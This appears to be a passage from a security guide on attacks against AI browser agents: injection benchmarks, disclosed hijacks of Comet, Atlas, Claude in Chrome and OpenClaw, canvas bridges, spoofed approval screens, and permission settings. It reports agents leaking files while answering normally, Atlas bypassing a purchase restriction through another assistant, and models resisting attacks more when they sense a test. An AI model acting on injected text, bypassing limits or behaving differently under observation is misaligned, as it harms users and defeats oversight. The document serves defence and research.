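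Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages in two separate tests, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had labelled the same page as an attack in the classification test. A high detection score therefore cannot replace a test of the agent performing tasks. False alarms are also a problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at detection, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

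### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues studied 4,608 runs by six leading models on four benchmarks, including WASP. When asked to classify the purpose of each run, the models labelled more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, some models also mentioned unprompted that they were being evaluated.

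The researchers then added a statement that the run was an evaluation. On DoomArena, another of the four benchmarks, this lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated statement of the same length did not lower it. Recognising a test can therefore make a model more resistant, so benchmark results may underestimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

The size of that error is unknown. A direct statement is a stronger hint than an artificial-looking website, and the models had recognised many of the runs without one. Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 50 more realistic tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP. They also designed the tasks to be more challenging, so harder attacks may account for much of the difference.

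### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table below shows how much the main tests differed.

| Study | Models | Attacker's effort | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WASP*, partial | Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple text written by people | Agent began to follow the attack | 16–86% |
| *WASP*, complete | The same | The same | Attack reached its final goal | 0–17% |
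| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o in five frameworks | Persuasive requests built into the page | Unsafe action appeared in the agent's log | 67.5% on average |
| Saban, longer tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Text written by hand, without revision | Agent carried out the injected goal | 0 of 140 |
| Chen and colleagues, unchanged | Seven models | One attempt with text from live sites | Goal met in the answer or the sandbox | 0.49–4.00% |
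| Chen and colleagues, revised | The same seven | Up to 64 attempts | The same | 30.7–95.4% |

The GPT-5.5 attacker had up to 64 attempts and feedback after each failure, while Saban's handwritten attacks on GPT-5.4 had neither. The rates in the table, 65% for GPT-5.5 and zero for GPT-5.4, therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is safer.

Even within a single study, the ranking of two models can depend on the attack. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, unchanged injections succeeded 0.49% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, but revised injections succeeded far more often against GPT-5.5. An operator worried about crude attacks copied across many sites might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, while one who expects a determined attacker might prefer Sonnet 5.

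How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent can access. For example, an attack that needs an inbox cannot succeed if the agent doesn't have one. Wu and colleagues gave some agents a test card number that an attacker could request through a page, while Chen and colleagues supplied imitation files and messages. Because the data was not real, these studies measure whether an agent takes a harmful action. The damage in practice would depend on the user's real accounts.

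Benchmarks also contain different kinds of attack. *ANGLER* (2026), a paper on testing web agents, describes three benchmarks, of which WASP follows attacks from start to finish, TRAP concentrates on persuasive content, and RedTeamCUA combines websites with a computer's operating system. According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compares the contents of several benchmarks, a defence that does well on one may not cover other kinds of attack. The most useful comparisons test different agents on the same tasks, with the same attacker and definition of success.

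### How small risks add up

Even a low success rate can matter if an agent encounters many hostile pages. If each page has a 1% chance of redirecting the agent, the agent's chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. In general, if each of n pages has a chance p of redirecting the agent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

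Saban's result leaves room for concern. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 2.6%, the same formula gives about a 93% chance of at least one successful attack in 100 exposures. The true rate could also be far lower, and 140 episodes are too few to tell.

The calculation assumes that the exposures are independent, meaning that the result of one attack does not affect the chance that the next one succeeds. If they are not independent, the total risk could be lower or higher than 63%. If 100 pages carry the same text and the agent uses the same model each time, an agent that resists the first page will probably resist most of the others, so the total risk may be much lower. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

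The formula's predictions were far off in the revision test by Chen and colleagues. For 64 independent attempts at the initial rate, it predicts success on about 73% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 27% for GPT-5.5, but the actual figures were 31% and 65%. The formula was unlikely to fit because the attempts were revisions rather than simple repeats, but real attackers also revise their work.

The 100 exposures in the example are all to hostile pages. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, an agent would have to read about 100,000 pages to encounter that many. Chen and colleagues' collection cannot be used to estimate the real proportion, because they started with pages that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious. The proportion would also vary with the task, since attackers can more directly reach an agent that reads email from strangers than one that only visits a company's own site.

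## What weaknesses have been found in released browser agents?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, security researchers showed that they could hijack most of the well-known browser agents. Some put hostile text where the agent would read it. Others took over the connection that carries the user's commands to the agent, which needs a different fix.

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and some work for a rival browser maker. They have a commercial reason to make the flaws sound serious, so it helps to know whether the agent's vendor confirmed each flaw and what the researchers demonstrated.

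### Hostile text in comments, invitations and games

An early case involved Comet, Perplexity's browser. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that a stranger's comment on Reddit could let an attacker take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. The user only had to be signed in to Gmail and ask Comet to summarise the page containing the comment. Comet gave its model part of the page without separating that text from the user's request, so the model followed instructions hidden in the comment. The attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code from the inbox.

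Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, whose browser competes with Comet. They reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its account a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Perplexity told the news site CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data*. Both companies could be right if the patch stopped the attack Brave demonstrated but not others like it.

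Chaikin and Sahib also ask why an agent needs access to a user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and giving each task as few permissions as possible. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas. Other researchers later hijacked Atlas anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* reported that Brave also found flaws in another agentic browser, Fellou.

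Zenity Labs (2026) published a group of flaws in Comet and other agentic browsers on March 3 under the name PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, an older trick that persuades people to run something harmful on their own computers. The attacker sent a calendar invitation containing hostile text, and the attack began when the user asked Comet to handle the invitation. In one version, Comet read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker while giving the user the expected answer. In another, Comet misused the password manager 1Password to steal individual passwords or take over the whole account. The account takeover required the user to have 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked, according to Particle's *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*.

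Zenity calls the file theft "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker. The user still has to give the agent an ordinary task, but people who use an assistant to manage their calendar will do that often. The files are stored outside any browser profile, so using a separate profile would not protect them. Either the browser has to block the agent from opening them, or the operator has to run the browser in a sandbox that has no access to them.

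Zenity reported the flaws to Perplexity on October 22, 2025. According to Particle, researchers got around a fix released on January 23, 2026, and Perplexity patched Comet again in February, before Zenity published. 1Password said the root cause was in Comet rather than in its own product, but issued an advisory and added optional protections.

Zenity presented further attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They affected Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge with Copilot, and began with an email, a calendar invitation or a link in a social media post, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. With Claude in Chrome, a hostile email let an attacker take over the user's accounts on several sites.

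Atlas had a restriction that stopped it from clicking the final purchase button on Amazon. SecurityWeek reported that in Zenity's demonstration, Atlas got around this restriction by asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

OpenAI received this report in January and acknowledged it. According to SecurityWeek, there was no easy patch because the attack relied on a browser agent's intended ability to read a page and then act on other sites where the user is signed in. OpenAI withdrew Atlas three days after the findings became widely known. Public accounts of the other four products cover the attacks in more detail than the fixes.

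Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said of PleaseFix, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Zenity sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in this view, but Perplexity's incomplete fixes lend the view some support. Vendors can still prevent particular kinds of harm. For example, a calendar invitation, however it is worded, cannot get the browser to open local files for the agent if the browser's code never does so.

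LayerX, which sells browser security software, published an attack called BioShocking in June 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported it on June 24 in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The hostile page presented itself as a game in which the normal rules did not apply. For the attack to work, the user had to be signed in to a valuable account, open the page and ask the agent to play. The agent then gave the page login credentials from a private GitHub repository, treating this as part of the game. Like the persuasive pages that Wu and colleagues tested, the game made an unsafe step look like part of the user's task.

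The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser. LayerX had told the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. LayerX lists "patch failed" for Anthropic but doesn't explain what Anthropic changed or why the change didn't work.

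LayerX says that an attacker could also make an agent change passwords or install malware, but it only demonstrated copying one plain-text file in a controlled environment. It doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

Hostile text can also arrive in a link to a legitimate website. Ynetnews' *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites* reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks found attackers could hide instructions in a URL fragment, the part of a web address after the "#" sign. The attack affected Gemini, Copilot and Comet. Browsers do not send the fragment to the website, so its owner cannot see or filter out the hostile text. AI Central's *Open Sesame* describes LayerX's October 2025 version for Comet, which also put the instructions in a web address.

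A misled agent might also open a page that attacks the browser itself. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source software on which they and Chrome are based. An attacker could combine prompt injection with a known, unpatched flaw to take control of the whole browser.

### Taking over the agent's controls

An agent needs a channel for its user's requests, such as a chat page, a phone app or another program on the same computer. If an attacker can send requests through that channel, the model has no basis for treating them differently from the user's own. In the dental example, a well-trained model might ignore a patient's review that told it to forward the user's email. If the same instruction arrived through the user's chat, it would look like an ordinary request, and a model that refused all such requests would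 be useless to its user.

The software therefore has to authenticate the connection by checking who is sending commands before it passes them to the model. Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't solve this problem.

A flaw known as ClawJacked in OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, let any website that a user visited in an ordinary browser take control of the agent if OpenClaw was running with a guessable password, according to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 26, 2026). The user did not have to click anything, install an extension or ask the agent to read the page.

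The Gateway gave more trust to connections from the same computer, on the assumption that they came from the user's own programs. But code in a web page also runs on the user's computer, so it received the same trust. The same-origin policy does not block this type of connection. According to a longer paper by Oasis Security, in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations allowed a page to make one without warning the user, while Safari blocked it.

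The Gateway also set no limit on wrong passwords from local connections, and it approved new devices on those connections without asking the user. Oasis Security's test page could try hundreds of passwords a second. At 500 a second, an attacker could try 100,000 likely passwords in 200 seconds. OpenClaw users could instead choose a token, which is a long random string. A random 128-bit token, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

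An attacker who guessed the password gained administrator access and could give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, search the user's private messages and run commands on connected devices. OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. Oasis Security gives the fixed version as 2026.2.25, but *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives it as 2026.2.26, so the later version is the safer one to look for when checking an old installation. Oasis Security has a commercial interest in such flaws because it sells software that controls what agents can access, but the developers' response confirms that this one was real.

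Proper authentication can stop this attack at several points. When a page opens such a connection, the browser sends the page's origin, so the Gateway can refuse every page except its own control interface. Long random tokens and limits on failed attempts prevent guessing. If the user must also approve each new device, a password alone is not enough to connect. Ordinary code does all these checks, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

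In January 2026, researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal an OpenClaw user's token after one click, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The control interface sent the token to a server without checking that the server was the user's own Gateway. The attacker could then use the token to control the real Gateway and run code through it. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public.

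### Malicious extensions

A browser extension can also take over an agent's controls. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which one malicious extension could hijack the assistants in five products. The attacks worked only if the extension was already running in the user's browser.

*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that each assistant took commands from a single trusted web page belonging to its vendor. Extensions are not supposed to command the assistant, but many, such as ad blockers, have permission to change web pages. Weizman's extension had that permission and another for changing network traffic, so it could insert its own code into the trusted page. The assistant then accepted the extension's commands as if they came from the vendor. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) distinguishes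 this technique, called "prompt forcing", from prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions.

| Product | What the extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | Read local files and profile data, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, profile data and browsing history, take screenshots | Paid $7,000 |
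| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | Fixed in July 2026; paid $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Paid $600 |

The payments are bug bounties, which companies give to people who report flaws. They suggest that all five vendors took the reports seriously, but they don't show that Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic have fixed the problem. The findings on those three companies' products come from Forever Security's own account. The two flaws with public severity scores are Chrome's, rated 8.8 out of 10, and Edge's, rated 4.2.

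Checking the origin of the commands would not have stopped BragJack, because they came from the trusted page. To authenticate these commands, the browser has to keep extensions out of that page or require proof that code inserted into the page cannot supply. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also warns that a highly privileged assistant could let attackers send commands to the core of the browser.

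An attacker gains much more by hijacking the agent if their extension has few permissions of its own. An extension that can read every page can already copy a user's webmail without the agent's help. But in Chrome, Weizman's extension also gained access to files, the camera and the microphone, which web-page permissions don't provide.

LayerX found that any other browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude in Chrome malicious instructions, as IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reported in May. An attacker could use the flaw to extract files, emails and code from the user's signed-in sessions and to erase evidence. According to AI Central, Claude in Chrome has more than seven million downloads.

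In July 2026, Manifold Security published another way for an extension to misuse Claude in Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the user had made it. Another extension could imitate the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently. Browsers mark clicks that a page's script generates, so Claude in Chrome could have checked for that mark.

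The most recent of these disclosures, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, 2026, described a flaw in Claude Dispatch. Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. An extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on any computer where Claude Desktop was signed in to the same account. For example, if an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on their home computer could run code on the laptop, even if the employer controlled every extension on its own machines.

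Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying weakness remains because other features, such as Claude Code Remote Control, also let the web direct an agent on the user's computer. Forever Security has an interest in this wider claim, since it sells security products and tells companies to control both extensions and agents. Academic researchers have raised a related concern about site isolation, a protection in which browsers keep pages from different origins in separate processes. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues argue that agents create new risks because they often have to work across those boundaries.

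### Attempts and confirmed losses

The disclosures above describe demonstrations by researchers. The Hacker News says that nobody had seen the BragJack attacks in real use. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* says only that Zenity's August research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

Chen and colleagues collected thousands of injections from live websites, which shows that people do publish hostile text for agents to find. The collection is not evidence that any user lost money or data.

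In the confirmed thefts, malicious extensions took data directly rather than by hijacking a browser agent. *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data* (Underhill, 2026) reports that more than 900,000 Chrome users exposed their AI chatbot conversations by installing extensions that posed as productivity tools. CyberScoop's *Some ChatGPT browser extensions are stealing your data* describes at least 16 ChatGPT extensions, identified by LayerX, that could intercept session tokens, which let an attacker use someone's account without a password. These cases make BragJack more worrying because they show that attackers can persuade many people to install a malicious extension.

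Oasis Security reports that in February 2026 researchers found more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's community marketplace. The add-ons looked like useful tools but installed programs that stole information or gave attackers access to the user's computer.

The lack of confirmed losses from hijacked browser agents is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because victims might not notice. In the PleaseFix demonstration, Comet gave the user a normal answer while it sent away their files. OpenClaw's Gateway did not record the wrong passwords tried in a ClawJacked attack. A victim who found an unfamiliar order or a leaked document might also have no reason to suspect the agent. However, attackers may have little need to hijack agents while extensions can steal the same data directly.

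## What risks does a canvas add?

A canvas page can run scripts, load material from the internet and send messages to the application that displays it. The messages are the biggest risk, because the application may pass them to the agent as if the user had written them.

In the earlier example, an agent wrote a page comparing three dental clinics. A picture of the same table could also show a wrong price, but the page contains code that can run. The user can't assume that the code is safe just because their own agent wrote it, since the agent may have read a hostile website first and followed its instructions.

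A widget may also load code libraries from elsewhere. OpenClaw warns that these libraries run inside the widget, where they can see its content and use any access it has. Loading a library also reveals the user's IP address to the company that hosts it.

Network limits reduce the harm such code can do. In OpenClaw, a widget in the chat cannot fetch data from outside services. A widget that the user or agent has pinned to a dashboard can contact only addresses that the agent declared and the session's permission policy allowed. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode similarly limits network access from ChatGPT's canvas. Data could still leave an OpenClaw widget through WebRTC, a browser technology for direct connections between devices, and OpenClaw's developers have accepted this remaining gap.

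### How the bridge works

The link between a canvas page and the application around it is known as a bridge. Suppose the clinic comparison has a button marked "Check Saturday". The bridge might work like this:

1. The application opens a frame or a web view, which is a small browser window inside an app, and loads the page.
2. It gives the page's scripts a function for sending messages to the application.
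3. The user presses the button, and a script calls the function with the text "Look for Saturday appointments at these clinics".
4. The application checks the message and passes it to the agent as a request.
5. The agent carries out the request with whatever tools it has.

The page has no access to the user's email or files, but the agent that receives its messages may have access to both. The application therefore has to check which page sent each message. A web view can move to another page, for example when somebody follows a link, and if the function is still available, the new page can use it too. ClawJacked exploited a similar weakness in the Gateway.

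Besides requiring a recent click or key press, OpenClaw's web interface now accepts messages only from the widget's original page, and closes the channel if the frame moves to another page. The widget must be visible and in use. It can send at most ten messages a minute, each up to 4,000 characters long. OpenClaw also rejects messages that start with a slash, so a widget cannot issue chat commands such as the one that approves a pending action.

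These checks confirm that the user clicked, but not that they knew what the button would send. The text appears in the chat as an ordinary message from the user, but by the time they can read it, the agent has started work.

### Three flaws in OpenClaw's canvas

OpenClaw fixed three canvas flaws between February and April 2026. Two were in bridges that accepted messages from the wrong pages, and the third was in the rules for who could open canvas pages.

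| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android web view (CVE-2026-35643) | Before 2026.3.22 | 2026.3.22 | High (8.8 or 8.6, depending on the scoring system) |
| iOS bridge (CVE-2026-41398) | 2026.4.1 and earlier | 2026.4.2 | Medium (6.9) |
| Canvas routes (GHSA-cjv3-m589-v3rx) | 2026.2.19-2 and earlier | 2026.2.21 | Moderate (6.3) or high (7.3), depending on the database |

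The Android app did not check which page was using its bridge. According to OSV's *GHSA-cxmw-p77q-wchg* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a page from an untrusted origin could insert instructions into the app. The fixed version checks the page's origin and rejects messages from untrusted pages. The severity score is for an attack that requires some action by the user.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35643* (2026), a separate record of the same flaw, states that a hostile page could run malicious code in the Android app. The advisory's title also mentions code execution, but its description covers only the injected instructions.

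OSV's *GHSA-4p4f-fc8q-84m3* (2026) reports that the iOS app did check where pages came from, but accepted messages from ordinary pages on the local network or on a tailnet, a private network that links a user's devices over the internet. An attacker's page could start unauthorised agent runs in the user's active session, which interfered with the session and used up its budget. These runs did not have the owner's privileges, and the demonstrated impact did not include owner-only actions or arbitrary commands on the host computer. The fixed app accepts such messages only from trusted canvas addresses.

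The third advisory concerns canvas routes, the web addresses at which the Gateway serves canvas pages. OpenClaw is normally meant to receive requests from the same, trusted computer, but some operators deliberately open the routes to a local network or tailnet. In those setups, the old checks could give access to more people than the operator intended, according to OSV's *GHSA-cjv3-m589-v3rx* (2026). One fallback relied on the IP address, which is weak evidence of identity because several devices can share one.

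OpenClaw removed that fallback and now requires a token or a permission tied to the session. The advisory describes the change as defence in depth (an extra layer of protection) and rates the practical exposure as lower when a single operator uses a trusted computer. GitLab's *GHSA-cjv3-m589-v3rx* (2026) gives the flaw the higher of the two severity scores in the table.

The February update did not fix every problem with canvas access. Until version 2026.3.23, the Gateway still let requests from the same computer skip the canvas's authentication, according to OSV's *GHSA-6mqc-jqh6-x8fc*. OpenClaw had already fixed ClawJacked, which exploited a similar trust in local connections. Anyone with an old installation needs to update to version 2026.4.2 or later to have all four fixes.

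### How OpenClaw's canvas has changed

The earlier, browser-like version of OpenClaw's Mac canvas was still current in early 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Canvas* (2025), whose text dates from December 2025 to February 2026. A page in that canvas could also start an agent run through a special link. The app asked the user to confirm the run unless the link contained a valid key.

By November 22, 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a narrower replacement panel that also disables widgets' actions. The button in the clinic comparison would appear there, but pressing it would not send the agent a message. The documentation gives no date or reason for the change. The advisories are not good evidence of a motive, because the two bridge flaws were in the phone apps rather than the Mac panel.

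Other parts of the canvas can now do more. According to an older copy of OpenClaw's widget documentation, widgets could not load any outside files. They can now load code from listed public hosts and play audio and video from any HTTPS address.

A dashboard can also show an outside website in its own frame, where the site can run scripts and store data. According to OpenClaw's *Dashboard Architecture*, OpenClaw does not give the site a bridge or any access token, and it blocks its own control interface from loading in the frame. This is safer than the old combination of outside pages and a bridge, because the website can appear beside the chat with no channel to the agent.

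### Free-form pages or approved components

Developers can let an agent or an outside company supply any HTML page and confine the page to an isolated frame. Or they can accept only a description of the interface and build it from components already trusted in the application.

MCP Apps is an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A company that offers a tool through MCP can supply a page to go with it, which the chat application displays in an isolated frame in the conversation. In the launch post's example (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a database query returns hundreds of rows, and the user can sort and filter them on the page without asking the model each time.

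*SEP-1865*, a draft specification by Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), requires the application to put every such page in a sandboxed frame. If the application is a web page, it must separate itself from the framed page with a sandbox on a different origin. By default, the framed page cannot connect to outside domains. Its developer can declare the domains it needs, and the application must block all others. The page can still call tools, add messages to the conversation and update the information given to the model, but these requests go through the application, which can log or refuse them.

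The developer writes the list of domains, so a malicious developer could include their own server. The specification recommends warning users when a page needs outside access, but does not require it. Applications can also choose whether to ask the user before a page calls a tool, so two applications could both follow the specification but protect their users quite differently.

OpenClaw displays MCP Apps and its own widgets in two nested frames. The outer frame has a separate origin and passes messages to and from the application. The inner frame holds the page, which cannot read the application or the outer frame. OpenClaw also ties any extra permissions for a widget to the exact code that was approved, so the widget needs approval again if the agent changes the code.

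A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), an open-source format promoted by Google, uses trusted components instead. The agent sends structured data that names components such as text fields and buttons, and the application builds them from its own catalogue. For the clinic comparison, the agent could request a table only if the catalogue included one. A2UI describes the format as "not executable code", so the application doesn't have to run scripts written by the agent.

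A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) also restricts the functions an agent can call in the application. The application must reject a call if the function is missing from the catalogue, is reserved for the application or needs a user's click that has not happened. Opening a web address requires a click, so an agent cannot do it alone. The project's main page still lists version 0.9.1 as the production release and 1.0 as a release candidate, so existing applications may follow older rules.

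A2UI's protection depends on what developers put in the catalogue. If they add a component that embeds a web page, they have to isolate that page themselves. The format also cannot protect a badly designed bridge. OpenClaw's iOS flaw was in its bridge for A2UI, and the attacker's page could send messages through it whatever format the agent used.

A2UI is the safer choice for simple forms and tables, because it gives an attacker fewer ways to run code or contact the network. An unusual chart or a small game may need code that no catalogue contains, so an isolated frame with strict network limits is a reasonable choice for those.

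### Imitation login and approval screens

An agent-made page can imitate a bank's login form or the application's own approval screen, and neither design prevents this. Browser developers call this spoofing, which Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* defines as untrusted web content that imitates the browser's interface so closely that the user cannot tell the two apart.

Trusted components could even make a deceptive screen more convincing. Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents the native look of the agent's output as an advantage, but a request for a password would also look like part of the application.

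Salomon and colleagues, who designed MCP Apps, include phishing in their list of threats and warn that a sandboxed page can still show misleading content. They do not report an actual case.

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) generated 4,000 interface descriptions for applications such as booking services and online shops, 1,000 of them malicious. Some malicious ones had extra fields for passwords or card details. Others put a harmless label, such as "View invoice", on a button that would delete an account. All 4,000 passed the format checks, which test whether a description has the right structure but not whether a button does what its label says.

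The researchers then tested three automatic detectors on 800 of the descriptions, including 200 malicious ones. The best detector, trained on labelled attacks, caught 148 of the 200 and wrongly flagged three of the 600 harmless descriptions. A second detector, trained only on harmless examples, caught 147 attacks but raised 39 false alarms. Misleading button labels were the hardest attacks to detect because the rest of the screen looked normal.

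This study shows that deceptive interfaces can pass format checks, but not that they fool people. Uddin and Hajira did not test users or live products, and their attackers did not adapt to the detectors. The study also cannot show how often a hijacked agent would produce such an interface.

Network limits give some protection against a fake login form, since a stolen password is less useful if the page cannot send it anywhere. They protect less against a fake approval screen, which may need only a click. OpenClaw blocks widgets from sending chat commands, so a widget cannot approve a pending action that way, but a button can still send the agent an ordinary request in the user's name.

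Salomon and colleagues recommend that applications clearly mark the edges of sandboxed content. This helps only if users notice the marking and know what it means. An application can also show its real approval requests outside the canvas, in a part of the window where no page can draw.

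## Why must an operator approve these tools, and what does each setting control?

An operator who turns on a browser tool gives the agent access to every account its browser profile is signed in to, whether or not the task needs it. The model that uses those accounts also reads text written by strangers.

OpenClaw warns that when the Gateway runs on a different machine from the browser, browser control amounts to "operator access" to whatever the profile can reach. The operator should therefore be the one to decide whether to turn the tool on.

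Some products, though, don't require approval first, so the operator may have to turn the tool off. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome on by default for organisations on its Team plan. OpenClaw withholds the browser from sandboxed sessions, but it doesn't sandbox any sessions by default.

### Four separate decisions in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has several settings that are easy to confuse because they all seem to decide what the agent is allowed to do. They control four different things:

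| Decision | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | Tool policy | No filter on core tools |
| Where the tools run | Sandbox | Off, so tools run on the host computer |
| Who may command the agent | Direct-message pairing and group lists | On most chat apps, strangers must wait for approval |
| Which devices may connect | Device pairing | Manual approval, except for official phone apps with a valid setup code |

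These defaults restrict who can message the agent more than what its tools can do. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. But OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the default agent as a personal assistant that serves one trusted operator and runs commands on the host computer without asking.

That combination would suit an agent that took in text only from people its operator had approved. But text from a hostile web page can reach the agent without a pairing code, because it arrives in a session that an approved person started. OpenClaw can also restrict tools by who sent the request, but the tool-policy section of its *Configuration* warns that this doesn't authenticate the other content the model reads.

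### Why a denial wins

Tool policy determines which tools the model can call. OpenClaw applies it in layers, including rules for the whole system, a particular model provider, one agent and sandboxed sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, each layer can remove tools but cannot restore one that an earlier layer denied, so the agent gets only the tools that every layer permits.

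If an operator denies the browser for the whole system, a new agent can't use it, even if the agent's copied settings allow it. If the most specific rule took precedence instead, one overlooked permission could give an agent access to the user's accounts again. The operator might never notice that an agent has a tool it doesn't need, but will soon notice a missing tool when somebody needs it.

A system-wide denial blocks the browser and canvas tools more reliably than a tool profile does. Tool profiles are OpenClaw's ready-made lists of tools and are unrelated to browser profiles. The "minimal", "coding" and "messaging" tool profiles all leave out the browser and canvas tools. But a tool profile set for one agent replaces the system-wide one, so an agent with the "full" profile could regain the browser unless the operator has also denied it system-wide.

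A denylist must also include the exact name of each tool or its group. OpenClaw's example denies "browser" and "canvas", but widgets are displayed by a separate tool, "show_widget". An operator who wants no agent-made pages must also deny that tool. Denying the whole user-interface group covers all three, along with the group's other tools. An allowlist avoids the problem because it blocks every tool that isn't on it, including any that a later version adds.

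Tool policy controls which tools an agent can call, but not what an allowed tool does. OpenClaw warns that denying the file-writing tools doesn't make an agent read-only if it can run shell commands. For the same reason, denying the browser tool doesn't keep such an agent off the web. The operator also has to limit its network access, which the sandbox can do.

### What the sandbox denies

OpenClaw's sandbox is usually a container on the same computer. It holds the agent's tools but not the Gateway, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The operator can sandbox every session, every session except the user's main one, or none.

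According to the sandboxing part of OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a sandboxed session by default denies access to the browser, the canvas, connected devices, scheduled jobs, Discord and the gateway tool, which manages OpenClaw itself. The session can still run shell commands and edit files, but only inside a container that has no network connection by default. A browser is harder to contain this way because its most serious effects happen on other people's websites.

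To give a sandboxed agent a browser, the operator has to permit the tool and choose which browser the agent may control. OpenClaw can start one in a container, without the user's everyday logins, or let the agent control the browser on the host computer, which may be signed in to the user's accounts. Both options are off by default, and OpenClaw advises leaving host control off for sandboxed agents unless the operator trusts them.

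Chromium normally confines code from web pages in its own sandbox, but OpenClaw always turns that sandbox off in the container browser because containers lack the system features it needs. A page that exploited a flaw in Chromium would therefore only have to escape the container. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". OpenClaw's sandbox also cannot protect an account that the user signs in to inside it.

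If the operator sandboxes everything except the main session, the same agent may have a browser in the user's private chat but not in a group chat, because group chats don't count as the main session. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the rules that apply to a session.

### "Elevated" mode does not unlock the browser

Elevated mode affects only shell commands, although its name suggests administrator rights over every tool. According to OpenClaw's *Elevated mode*, it lets a sandboxed agent run those commands outside the sandbox. The operator must enable the mode and list the people who may use it. The mode cannot restore a tool that the tool policy denies, such as the browser tool. If sandboxing is off, commands already run on the host, so the mode doesn't change where they run.

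Elevated mode is still a serious permission because commands on the host can reach files and programs that the sandbox would have kept from the agent, including the user's own browser. An operator who denies an agent the browser tool for safety has good reason to deny it elevated mode too.

### Approving people and approving devices

OpenClaw uses the word "pairing" for two kinds of approval. In one, a stranger who sends the agent a direct message receives an eight-character code that expires after an hour, and OpenClaw ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, this approval covers only direct messages, not group chats.

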